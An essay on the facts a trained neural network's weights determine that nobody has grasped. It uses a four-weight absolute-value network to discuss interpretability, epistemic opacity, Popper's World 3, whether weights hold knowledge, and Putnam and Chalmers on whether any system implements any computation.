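# Facts about a trained neural network that nobody has grasped

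## What do the designers of a neural network know about it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. It takes an input encoded as numbers, such as an image or a passage of text, puts it through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple comparisons, and produces an output, such as a label for the image or a guess at the next word. People write the program that does this arithmetic, but an automatic procedure called training sets the adjustable numbers, changing them repeatedly until the outputs are good enough.

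The designers of a neural network have all its parameters on disk and can run it as often as they like, but they usually can't explain how it gets its results. This suggests that the parameters determine many facts about the network that nobody has grasped. Whether this is right depends on what sort of facts these would be, which is easiest to examine in a network small enough to understand completely.

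### A network with four weights

A network consists of units arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Many units also add a constant to the sum, called the bias, which counts as a weight too because training adjusts it. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers that the units produce while the network processes an input are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

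Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018), in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, give a network that computes the absolute value of a number exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The network has one input, a middle ("hidden") layer of two units, and one output. The weights into the two hidden units are 1 and −1, and the weights from them to the output are both 1. It has no biases, so these four weights and the wiring are the whole network.

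When the input is −3, the first hidden unit receives −3 and outputs 0, and the second receives 3 and outputs 3. The network's output is 0 + 3 = 3, which is correct.

### What people choose and what training settles

Someone could type in those four weights by hand. With a network of any size nobody does. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what people specify instead: an architecture (how many units, in what arrangement), a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on the data. The usual learning rule is some version of gradient descent:

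θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

In this formula, θ(t) is the full list of weights after t steps, L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss increases with each weight. The learning rate η is a small number that controls the size of the steps. The weights start at random values, and each step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose the absolute-value network has three correct weights, but the weight into the second hidden unit is −0.5 instead of −1. For the input −3, the network then outputs 1.5 instead of 3. If the loss is the squared error, it is 2.25, and the gradient for the faulty weight is 9. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step moves the weight from −0.5 to −0.59, which raises the output to 1.77. (A real step would also change the other weights.) Many such steps, on many examples, can bring the network close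 to the right function without anyone deciding that one unit should handle positive numbers and another negative ones.

Training does sometimes produce that arrangement. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a network with six hidden units that was trained to compute the absolute values of three inputs at once. For each input, the trained network had one "positive side" unit and one "negative side" unit, as in the formula, except that the weights could be rescaled, because doubling the weight into a unit and halving the weight out of it doesn't change the output. The researchers then gave a network 100 inputs and only 40 hidden units, where the same arrangement would need 200. When most of the inputs were non-zero, each unit served a single input. When each input had only about one chance in a thousand of being non-zero, every unit served many inputs at once, and the network still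 computed a useful approximation using a scheme that nobody had designed.

Training can also miss a solution that the designers know exists. Lu and colleagues trained networks with ten layers, two units wide, on the absolute value, a function that two layers can represent exactly. About 90% of the time, the trained network gave the same output for every input, roughly 0.87, which is the average of |x| over the training range. Changing the optimiser or the method for choosing random starting weights made no difference. This collapse happens when both units in some layer output zero for every input. No information about the input then gets past that layer, the gradients for earlier layers vanish, and training can adjust only the constant that the network outputs. With a standard random start and no biases, each two-unit layer has a one-in-four chance of zeroing the signal from a given input,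 so the signal gets through nine layers only about 7.5% of the time. That figure is for a single input, not the whole function, so it is only a rough guide to how likely collapse is. *An in-depth look at approximation via deep and narrow neural networks* (2025) reports the same kind of collapse in later experiments.

Most of what a neural network's designers know about it is how it was made. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say roughly that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

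### Three kinds of fact

The network outputs 3 when its input is −3. This is an input-output fact, one about which output the network gives for which input. Anyone with the weights can check it in a few seconds.

The network also gives the same output for x and −x, whatever x is. This follows from the four numbers 1, −1, 1, 1, but a designer could type them in without ever thinking of it. Replacing x by −x swaps the activations of the two hidden units, and because the two output weights are equal, the sum stays the same. This argument covers infinitely many input-output facts, including ones about inputs that nobody has ever given the network.

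A mechanism fact concerns the steps between input and output. In the little network, the second hidden unit is active only when the input is negative. Outputs alone don't settle this. Consider a different network, for inputs between −10 and 10:

2 × ReLU(x) + ReLU(10 − x) − 10

For −3, its hidden units output 0 and 13, and the network outputs 0 + 13 − 10 = 3. For 3, they output 3 and 7, and the network outputs 6 + 7 − 10 = 3. The network gives the absolute value everywhere in that range, but it has no unit that responds only to negative inputs. Someone who could see only inputs and outputs in that range could not tell the two networks apart. Barez and colleagues point out that the same is true of large models, where it matters more, because of two models that behave identically on a test, one may rely on something robust and the other on a shortcut that fails when the data change.

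Content facts, the least familiar kind, are about what some internal state of a network stands for or carries information about. The clearest examples come from networks that process text. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into numbers. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in 2015 and 2016 examined the units of such networks one at a time and found some that tracked quotations, brackets or the length of the line, though nobody had programmed the networks to do so.

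Suppose a unit is active from an opening quotation mark until the closing one. Its activation of 0.9 on the seventh token is a matter of arithmetic. The claim that it tracks whether the text is inside a quotation ties that arithmetic to something in the text, and is harder to establish. The unit may instead track conversational style, which usually goes along with quotation marks in novels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that a pattern of activations is a representation when it has an appropriate correspondence with features of the input, a definition that depends heavily on what counts as appropriate.

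### Why having the weights isn't enough

Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, and say the difficulty in understanding a network is "not opacity, but complexity". Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare researchers to a physicist who could see and move every particle at will. They suggest that a network's higher-level properties supervene on its low-level mathematical facts, which means that two networks can't differ in the former without differing in the latter. Even if the low-level facts determine the higher-level properties in this way, it doesn't follow that anyone can work out those properties from them.

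Part of the problem is the number of possible inputs. Working out what a text network does with any one input is easy. But if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, possible inputs of just ten tokens, the length of a short sentence. A machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need around 3 × 10^27 years to try them all.

The number of possible inputs can't fully explain why a large network is hard to understand. The absolute-value network accepts infinitely many inputs and is easy to understand, because one line covers them all. If such a line exists for a large network, nobody has it, and a finished table of 10^47 rows wouldn't supply it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys makes a similar point about computer simulations, citing the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg thought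 it would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", with no indication of where in it to find turbulence or temperature.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls this predicament epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements at a given time. It is *essentially* opaque to someone who cannot know them all, given the kind of being they are. Opacity is therefore relative to a person and a time. For example, the four-weight network is opaque to a reader who has never seen it, but stops being opaque to that reader after a minute of study.

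Whether a large network is opaque in the stronger sense depends on what counts as relevant, which Humphreys says varies with the kind of process. If every multiplication counts, no human being will ever know them all, and the network is essentially opaque to people. If only the few steps of some algorithm that the multiplications carry out count, the network may be opaque only for now. Much of the disagreement over whether people can understand neural networks seems to be about which standard applies.

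Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, makes a finer distinction between three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware with particular data. Someone can have one without the others. For example, cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this.

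According to Creel, trained networks lack functional transparency. Given the weights and an image, one can follow every unit's response through to the final classification, at least in a smaller network, so in one sense it is clear how the code works. It remains unclear why the classification is right, or how much each unit contributed. People know the learning algorithm, gradient descent, because they wrote it, but they don't know the algorithm it produces in the weights.

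Creel doesn't accept Humphreys's earlier suggestion that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough for a human to examine every step, and she seems right. Examining a long computation could take more than a lifetime, and someone who finished might still have no idea how the steps work together. Following a few inputs all the way through isn't enough either. A person who traced only −3 through the absolute-value network would see a 0, a 3 and an output of 3, and could reasonably conclude that the network multiplies its input by −1.

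### Looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and their causal roles. Barez and colleagues require such work to deal with the network's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them, not just by noting correlations. In the small example, a researcher could intervene by holding the second hidden unit at zero. The output for every negative input then drops to 0, while the outputs for positive inputs stay the same. This is better evidence about what the unit does than observing that it tends to be active when the input is negative.

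Researchers have recovered whole algorithms from some small trained networks in this way. They have recovered much less from large language models, the networks behind chatbots. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the existing explanations as partial and covering processes simpler than the high-level abilities that people most want explained.

It is also unclear what such research recovers. A programmer's intention suggests which algorithm their code carries out, but a trained network has no such intention behind it. When someone says that a network runs a certain algorithm, or that a unit stands for quotation, they may be reporting an objective fact about the network or choosing a convenient way to describe it. Even if there are such facts, the available methods may mostly produce plausible stories instead of recovering them. An objective fact could also be out of reach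 because its shortest account is too long for anyone to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand at least the algorithms by which networks generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it's true.

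## Do the consequences of a system exist before anyone draws them?

The absolute-value network gives the same output for x and −x, and it is natural to say that it did so before anyone noticed. This assumes that something can follow from a set of weights without anyone having thought of it. Philosophers have long argued about that assumption, mostly using theories and numbers as examples. The philosopher of science Karl Popper is one of its best-known defenders.

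### Popper's World 3

In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, a lecture published in 1968, Popper divides what exists into three "worlds". One consists of physical objects and another of states of mind. The third, which he later called World 3, consists of the contents of theories, problems and arguments, as distinct from the paper they are written on and the thoughts of the people who read them. He admits that one could divide things differently, but he insists that there is knowledge in an objective sense, which doesn't depend on anyone knowing it.

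In one of his arguments, Popper asks the reader to imagine a disaster that destroys all machines and tools, along with everyone's knowledge of how to use them. If the libraries survive, and people can still learn from books, civilisation can recover after much suffering. If the libraries are destroyed too, he expects recovery to take many millennia. He takes this difference to show that World 3 is real and has a good deal of independence from people's minds.

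A similar comparison works for a trained network. If everyone forgot how they had made it but the file of weights survived, people could run the network again once they relearned how to use a computer. If they lost the file but remembered everything about the training, they would have to train again, and different random starting weights would produce different final weights. But this argument shows less than Popper wants, because books and files are physical objects. Someone who thinks that only physical things exist can say that the surviving ink changes readers' brains and that nothing else is going on.

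Popper's example of the logarithm tables is closer to the present question. A computer calculates and prints books of logarithms to, say, 50 decimals, and nobody ever looks at many of the figures. According to Popper, each of those figures represents a mathematical theorem and contains objective knowledge, although no author had it in mind and no reader will. He says the books are books because someone could understand them, even if nobody ever does, just as a nest is still a bird's nest if no bird ever lives in it.

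An important difference between these tables and a network is that the tables have every answer in print, while a file of weights has almost none. A network's output for an input that nobody has tried is more like a logarithm that the computer would have printed if someone had asked for another page.

### Facts that nobody put there

Popper's standard example of facts that nobody has written down comes from the natural numbers. He agrees with the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer that people constructed the number sequence. But nobody decided that some numbers would be odd, or that some would be prime. These are unintended consequences of counting, and problems about them can be very hard. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, dates from 1742 and still has no proof. Popper calls such things "hard facts", which people can discover but can't influence.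 In the same way, a designer who types in the weights 1, −1, 1 and 1 also gets the symmetry, and can't remove it without changing the weights.

*Three Worlds* (Popper, 1978) adds an example from physics. Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905. Later that year he found that the result now written E = mc² follows from it, which Popper thinks must have surprised him. The theory had other important consequences that he didn't think of in 1905, and it may have some that nobody will ever think of. Popper concludes that the theory can't simply be an aspect of Einstein's thoughts, because much of what follows from it was never in his thoughts.

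Alan Turing made a related point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He was replying to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing says that machines often surprise him, usually because he hasn't calculated carefully enough what they will do. He thinks people believe machines can't surprise anyone because they falsely assume that grasping a fact brings all its consequences to mind at once. If this were true, there would be no point in working anything out. Near the end of the paper, he predicts that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it.

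Turing's point is about the limits of minds, so it doesn't commit him to World 3. But it explains how a person can know all four weights of the little network and miss its symmetry. A person who has a large network on disk misses far more facts in the same way, and a few minutes of attention won't be enough to find them.

But not every unnoticed connection is a logical consequence. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson, starting from Popper's World 3, wrote about what he called undiscovered public knowledge. His best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. Some medical articles reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. Others reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have blood that is too viscous and platelets that clump too easily. The two groups of researchers hardly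 cited each other. Swanson, using only the published articles, suggested that fish oil might help. A small trial in 1989 found that it improved patients' tolerance of cold, but only when their Raynaud's was not due to another disease.

The libraries contained two sets of findings that together made it worth testing whether fish oil helps, but they did not contain the fact that it does, because the test could have failed. The symmetry of the absolute-value network needs no trial, because it follows from the weights with certainty. Other facts about what a network does or would do follow from its weights in the same way. A claim that one of its units tracks quotation is more like Swanson's suggestion that fish oil helps, because it relates the weights to something outside them.

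### The physicalist and the dualist

Popper says that he can't refute his opponents, only challenge them. In his account, physicalists hold that only physical things exist. On their view, there are scores, recordings and performances of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, and memory traces of it in people's brains, but no symphony over and above them. Similarly, a series of physical papers and brain processes led to the atom bomb, and no abstract theory had to play any part. Popper replies that this leaves out logic, because processes in Einstein's and Newton's brains can't contradict each other the way their ideas can.

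A physicalist can accept that the absolute-value network was symmetric before anyone noticed. The network runs on a chip, and its symmetry is a fact about what the chip would do with various inputs. A glass is fragile in much the same way, even if nobody ever drops it. If the chip stores the input as a 32-bit number, there are at most 2^32 possible inputs (about 4.3 billion), and an ordinary computer could try them all.

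The physicalist has trouble with the statement that the symmetry holds for *every* number x, because no machine can accept infinitely many inputs. Popper argues similarly that nothing physical can embody the sequence of natural numbers, because it is infinite, and yet mathematicians keep making discoveries about it. This may be a serious problem for physicalism about mathematics, but it hardly matters for the networks people run, which accept a finite (though enormous) number of inputs.

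Popper's other opponent is the dualist, who accepts that both minds and physical things exist but thinks that the content of a thought is just an aspect of somebody's thinking. Popper concedes that this looks plausible in some cases. Leonardo often thought that a machine could fly like a bird, and the content of this thought might be merely what those occasions had in common. The view is much less plausible for the consequences of relativity that occurred to nobody, and even less so for a trained network, where nobody thought of the weights either. If the symmetry began to exist only when someone noticed it, it is hard to see why the outputs for 3 and −3 already matched. The dualist could reply that the earlier match was just a physical fact about the chip, but then there were still facts about the network that nobody had recognised.

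### The intuitionist

Brouwer disagrees with Popper about what it means for a mathematical statement to be true. According to Brouwer's philosophy, intuitionism, mathematical objects are mental constructions, and to assert a theorem is to assert that there is a proof of it. So people aren't entitled to assume that every statement is either true or false. If they have no proof or refutation of Goldbach's conjecture, and no method that is sure to produce one, they shouldn't say that the conjecture must be either true or false.

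Popper admires Brouwer for seeing that people create mathematics. But he thinks that intuitionist logic fails to separate a claim from the evidence for it, which makes both harder to criticise. He also rejects equating existence with construction, at least for mathematical problems. People constructed the numbers, and problems about primes then arose without anyone constructing them.

An intuitionist can easily accept that the network is symmetric once someone has noticed the short proof, which is that replacing x by −x only swaps the two hidden activations. Popper quotes a passage in which Arend Heyting, Brouwer's student, distinguishes several grades of evidence. For Heyting, the statement 2 + 2 = 4 is as evident as anything in mathematics, while 1002 + 2 = 1004 is less evident because people establish it by reasoning instead of counting. The general statement (n + 2) + 2 = n + 4 has the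 character of a conditional: *if* someone has constructed a number n, they can carry out the construction that the equation describes. An intuitionist would read the statement that the network gives the same output for x and −x in the same way. A strict intuitionist might still refuse to say that it was true before anyone had the proof.

That refusal matters less for networks than it might seem to, because Brouwer's worry is about infinite collections. For example, one might ask whether any of the 10^47 possible ten-token inputs would make a certain text network produce a certain word next. There are finitely many inputs, and a computer can settle each one by running the network, so an intuitionist can agree that the answer is either yes or no, even though nobody will ever finish the search. Denying this requires the view that a check doesn't count if it is too long for anyone to carry out.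 Some philosophers hold that view, but it is more radical than Brouwer's.

### Who creates what follows?

Critics have also found Popper's World 3 hard to reconcile with his own picture of the creative scientist. He objects to Hegel, whom he reads as treating individuals as mere instruments of the spirit of their age, and insists that individual creativity is of the greatest importance. He says that new constructions add new objects to World 3, but also that it contains theories and arguments nobody has ever produced. If E = mc² was already there when Einstein finished his first paper on special relativity, it isn't clear what Einstein added by deriving it. The same doubt seems to apply to the theory itself, which was a possible theory before he thought of it.

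Popper admits false theories to World 3 alongside true ones, which raises a further difficulty. He suggests that the content of a theory is the set of its logical consequences, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Gottlob Frege began publishing a system of arithmetic in 1893, and Bertrand Russell pointed out to him in 1902 that it was contradictory. So if World 3 contains all the consequences of every theory that people have written down, then since 1893 it has contained every statement that can be expressed in Frege's system, and it is hard to see how it could grow by gaining more of them.

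The best reply is probably to stop treating World 3 as a store of statements and speak only of what follows from what. It has always been true that a network with the weights 1, −1, 1 and 1 would be symmetric. Once a designer or a training run produces an actual network with those weights, the symmetry is a fact about something that exists. People create a system in the sense that they pick it out from all the possible ones and write it down or build it. They then discover what follows. Frege's trouble can't arise for the input-output facts about a network, because the network gives exactly one output for each input.

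With a trained network, people mostly do not even do the picking out. Popper describes an animal that breaks through the undergrowth to reach water. Other animals follow because the going is easier, and eventually there is a path that none of them planned. Gradient descent is a bit like this, since each step makes a small local improvement and nobody has the final arrangement in mind. Popper also separates questions about how an animal makes a structure, such as a spider's web, from questions about the structure itself. He thinks we can learn more about how a structure was made by studying the structure than we can learn about the structure by studying how it was made. If he is right, network designers are at a disadvantage, because they mostly know how they made the network.

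### Is a network like a book?

A network, like a spider's web, could have many unrecognised properties without belonging in World 3. Popper gives language a central role in World 3. He says that when people put a thought into words, they turn it from a part of themselves into something that they and others can criticise. In the 1978 lecture he also includes paintings, aeroplanes, maps and building plans, and says that plans of action may include computer programs. He would presumably include the program that runs a network, which programmers wrote in a programming language, but it is less clear what he should say about the weights.

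A trained network might count as a system with consequences because its weights and wiring together amount to a formula, formulas are a kind of language, and people can criticise what they express. For example, anyone can point out that a network that outputs 1.5 for −3 is a bad way to compute absolute values. However, a formula such as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is not a claim until someone writes "|x| =" in front of it, which makes it a true one. A file of weights supplies only the right-hand side of an equation, and people have to supply the left. This is easy for the absolute-value network, but nobody knows what to write for a large language model, although the sentences it produces can be true or false.

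Popper's view of World 3 raises a harder problem. He argues that its theories are real because they change physical things, but he thinks they do so only through a mind that grasps them. Before anyone could build an atom bomb, physicists had to take an interest in relativity, work out its consequences and understand them. He accepts that computers can no doubt work out the consequences instead, if people have built them and thought out their programs.

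Nobody has thought out the weights of a large network, and deployed networks affect the physical world all the time. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, cites an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which Claude Code, a system that lets a language model write and run programs, worked out how to control a four-legged robot. It did so 19 times faster than the quicker of two human teams. People set the task and had written the text the model was trained on. But it seems that the robot moved as it did partly because of something in the weights that no person had grasped.

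A follower of Popper could reply that the network is just a machine. A thermostat turns on a boiler without a mind intervening, and nobody thinks this is a theory acting on the world. This reply is consistent, but it helps the physicalist. If a machine can write a working program for a robot without abstract contents playing a part, one may wonder why physicists needed them to build a bomb. Alternatively, the follower could accept that the network has contents and that they act without a mind. Popper left some room for this, since he said only that, as far as he knew, the influence of World 3 is always indirect. Choosing between these replies requires evidence about whether the internal states of a particular network have contents, which philosophical argument can't supply.

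### Do the weights hold knowledge?

A network can have consequences that nobody has recognised without those consequences amounting to knowledge. A stone has an exact mass that nobody has measured, but nobody would call this fact knowledge, let alone the stone's knowledge. The symmetry of the absolute-value network is a fact about the network in the same way. To call it knowledge, one would have to say what the network gets right about something other than itself, and what else knowledge requires.

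Popper requires very little for something to count as objective knowledge. He includes false theories, and says it is of no interest whether he is entitled to call his unread logarithms "knowledge". On that usage, a weight file that people could decipher might well qualify, but qualifying wouldn't mean much.

Monperrus starts from Popper's objective sense of "knowledge" but also requires a claim that is justified and true. He compares four media that can carry knowledge (speech, writing, the weights of language models, and computer code) on thirteen properties. In his view, code has all thirteen, while weights clearly have three. As files, weights persist when nobody has their contents in mind, and people can copy them without loss. They can also express most of what people know. They lack four of the other properties. They are imprecise, because a model may answer differently when someone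 rewords the question. A reader can't find a given piece of knowledge in them and read it. They contain no record of where each piece came from, and they can't carry out what they describe without help from code or a human reader. Monperrus gives them partial credit for the remaining six, which include being open to correction and to checking by machine.

Some of these verdicts are less certain than others. The evidence on rewording comes from a 2022 review, which can't show how consistent 2026 models are. Marking weights down because they need other software to do anything is also odd, since Monperrus counts data formats such as JSON as code even though a separate program has to read them. Anyone could save the four weights of the absolute-value network in a JSON file, read them, correct them one at a time and check the result by running the network. So the low marks seem to reflect the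 size of language models and the way training spreads information through them, rather than something true of weights in general.

The missing record of sources is a more serious problem by Monperrus's own standards. If knowledge includes its justification, and training doesn't preserve where a claim came from, then the weights contain at most the claim. He still calls them a medium of knowledge because people can recover facts from them by questioning the model.

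Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a trained network's internal mechanisms are implicit explanations of its behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand. They call this the Explanatory View and contrast it with treating the network as an oracle, whose predictions one believes only because it has been right before. They use the term *ur-explanation* for the ideal account of how a network behaves on a given range of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned. They call a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activations at each layer.

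Suppose someone explains the two absolute-value networks by saying that one unit passes on positive numbers, another flips the sign of negative ones, and the network adds the results. For an input of −3, this explanation predicts hidden activations of 0 and 3. The four-weight network has those activations. The other network, 2 × ReLU(x) + ReLU(10 − x) − 10, has activations of 0 and 13, so the explanation is wrong about that network, even though it predicts the correct output for every input between −10 and 10.

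Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network contains something for an explanation to be faithful to. They adapt Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are approximately true. Putnam said that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reason that a network's accurate predictions about new data would also be a miracle if its internal structures didn't correspond, at least roughly, to structures in the world. They apply the same reasoning to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation correctly predicts the network's activations at every layer, and holds up when the researcher intervenes on them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were badly wrong.

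The argument about the network's success is weaker than it looks. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a 2019 case in which researchers found that an image classifier that was good at recognising horses was responding to a watermark on the horse pictures in its dataset. The test pictures came from the same dataset, so the classifier did well on them too. Its success was no miracle, even though it had learned nothing about horses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. The argument is more persuasive when applied to a researcher's explanation, because the researcher can choose new inputs and interventions that would expose a mistake.

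It would also be safer to say that a trained network contains structure from which people could make an explanation than to say that it contains an implicit explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that structure in a system is what allows people to describe it more briefly than by listing every observation. Their example is a pendulum, whose swing one equation can summarise, but nobody says that a pendulum contains an implicit explanation of its swing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the best explanation depends on who wants it and what they want it for, which is hard to say of anything that was in the network before people came along. The structure still gives interpretability researchers something to look for, which is the main thing Ayonrinde and Jaburi want from the Explanatory View.

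Budding herself proposes that language models can have *tacit knowledge*, a notion she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. It falls between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A traditional expert system has explicit knowledge, because its programmers wrote down rules that it looks up as it runs. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs are the ones the rule would give, which is a very weak condition. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally well to a rule about pointy ears and a rule about slitted pupils, and its outputs on those pictures can't show which rule, if either, describes what it is doing. Tacit knowledge requires that the rule describe a structure inside the system that causes the behaviour, even though nobody could simply read the rule off.

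Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions, but Budding argues that language models can. One condition is roughly that cases under the same rule should have a common cause in the system. The absolute-value network does well by this standard, because its second hidden unit handles every negative input, and holding that unit at zero spoils all those outputs. A lookup table with the same outputs would fail, because deleting one entry would spoil only one answer. But it would be strange to say that a network with four weights knows anything about negative numbers. Budding's notion seems useful as a description of mechanism and is more informative than conformity, but it is further from the ordinary idea of knowledge than its name suggests.

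She describes the evidence from language models as preliminary. In 2022, researchers altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin instead of Paris. Some of its other answers also changed to match. For instance, it said that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. One would expect this if many of the model's answers about the tower depended on a single structure. However, Monperrus cites a 2024 study which found that such edits rarely change a model's answers about other facts that depend on the edited one. If so, the Brandenburg Gate may be a lucky example, and the model's answers about the tower's location may depend on several structures that the edit only partly changes.

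Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) deny that language models know anything. They were replying to Yildirim and Paul, who had suggested that the models acquire a kind of knowledge from learning to predict text. They don't accept that an ability to predict could amount to an understanding of causes. A tide table also makes excellent predictions, but nobody thinks it understands what causes the tides. The three also object to treating a language model as an agent rather than as a model that people build and use.

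Goddu, Noë and Thompson object to calling the model a knower. This doesn't count against the claim that the weights determine facts that nobody has recognised, or the claim that some of these facts concern structures that cause many of the model's answers. Similarly, someone who denies that a tide table knows anything can still use it to find out when the tide will be high.

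## Could any computation be read into any system?

Budding's account of tacit knowledge requires a rule to describe a structure that causes a system's behaviour. Checking this involves matching the steps of the rule to states of the system, and there are a great many ways to do so. If some way of matching always works, we learn nothing about a network from the claim that it carries out a certain algorithm.

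Hilary Putnam thought he had proved something close to this in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). He was attacking a view he had once held, that having a mind means running the right sort of program, on whatever hardware. The view relies on implementation, the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation that the system carries out. Putnam argued that this relation is far too easy to satisfy.

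### How to make a rock compute

A finite automaton is a list of states with a rule for which state comes next. The simplest kind has no inputs, so each state has one fixed successor. For example, an automaton with three states could go from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A.

Putnam assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because light and gravity from changing things around it keep affecting it. So if we watch a rock for six minutes, starting at noon, the states it passes through in the first minute don't recur in any later minute. We can call the first minute's range of states s1, the second minute's s2, and so on, and label these ranges as follows:

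| Minute starting | Rock's state | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | C |
| 12:03 | s4 | A |
| 12:04 | s5 | B |
| 12:05 | s6 | C |

The rock counts as being in state A whenever it is in s1 or s4, in B whenever it is in s2 or s5, and in C whenever it is in s3 or s6. Over the six minutes it goes through A, B, C, A, B, C, which matches the automaton's sequence. Each state followed from the one before it by the laws of physics, so Putnam says each state caused the next.

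The same six minutes can also be read as a run of a different automaton, in which A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads only to itself. In this reading, s1 is labeled A, s2 is labeled B, and the other four states are labeled C. The method works for any automaton without inputs and any object whose states don't repeat, so the rock implements all such automata at once.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, does not rely on the objection that "s1 or s4" is not a proper state of a rock, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. He also rejects the objection that the labels change with time, because s1 is a set of physical conditions and the clock only helps to identify it.

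Putnam admits that he can't extend the result to every automaton with inputs and outputs, since a rock doesn't have the right ones. He claims instead that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers describes one machine that outputs zero whatever its input, and another that checks whether its input is prime and then outputs zero either way. The two have the same input-output behaviour, so if Putnam is right, the first machine also tests for primes.

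This point matters more for neural networks than the rock example does. On Putnam's view, the two absolute-value networks, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2 × ReLU(x) + ReLU(10 − x) − 10, would each carry out every algorithm for the absolute value between −10 and 10, and there would be no facts about their mechanisms beyond the facts about their inputs and outputs.

The philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler argument. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle 1990) says that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would be running every program. Searle thought that a stricter definition of computation, requiring causal relations between program states, could probably block this result. His deeper claim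 was that something is a 0 or a 1 only relative to someone who treats it as one, whereas it has a mass however anyone treats it.

*Searle's Wall* (2013) objects that the same reasoning, applied to motion or meaning, has consequences nobody accepts. A passenger's speed, for instance, depends on whether we measure it against the train or the track. But nobody concludes that the speed is arbitrary, because physics determines it once we choose what to measure against.

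### What the rock can't do

Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only one run of the automaton. The rule that B leads to C covers what the system would do whenever it was in B, however it got there. If it had started to rain at 12:02, the rock might have ended up in a condition that isn't in the table. Putnam's argument that one state determines the next uses information about what the surroundings do during the next minute. With enough of that information one can predict anything, so the prediction doesn't show that the rock's own state is responsible for the next one.

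The labeling also leaves out any state that the run never reaches. Suppose the automaton has a fourth state, D, which leads to A. A run that starts from A never reaches D, so none of the rock's states is labeled D, and nothing about the rock corresponds to the rule that D leads to A.

Chalmers then shows how to get round these objections. He supposes that the rock contains a clock, a part that goes reliably through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays where someone puts it. Each state of the system now combines a clock reading with a dial setting. We can label the successive clock readings as a run that starts from A when the dial is at 1, and as a run that starts from D when it is at 2. Every rule of the automaton then holds, including those for states that don't come up. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems contain something like a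 dial and probably something like a clock, so Putnam's result still holds almost in full.

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to be worth implementing, since they only go through a sequence of states until they reach a loop. Adding inputs doesn't fully solve the problem, because a system that records all its inputs and has a dial implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. So the lazy machine would test for primes if someone attached a dial and a record of its inputs, which Chalmers admits is quite counterintuitive.

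He avoids this problem by requiring more structure. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of separate values, and each value has its own rule for how it depends on the previous ones. A physical system implements the automaton only if each value corresponds to a separate region of the system and the regions affect each other as the rules require for every combination of values.

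A fake implementation would then need an enormous amount of storage, because every part would have to keep a record of what all the parts had been doing. With three parts, the records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, times as long as at the start, which is too long for any rock to store.

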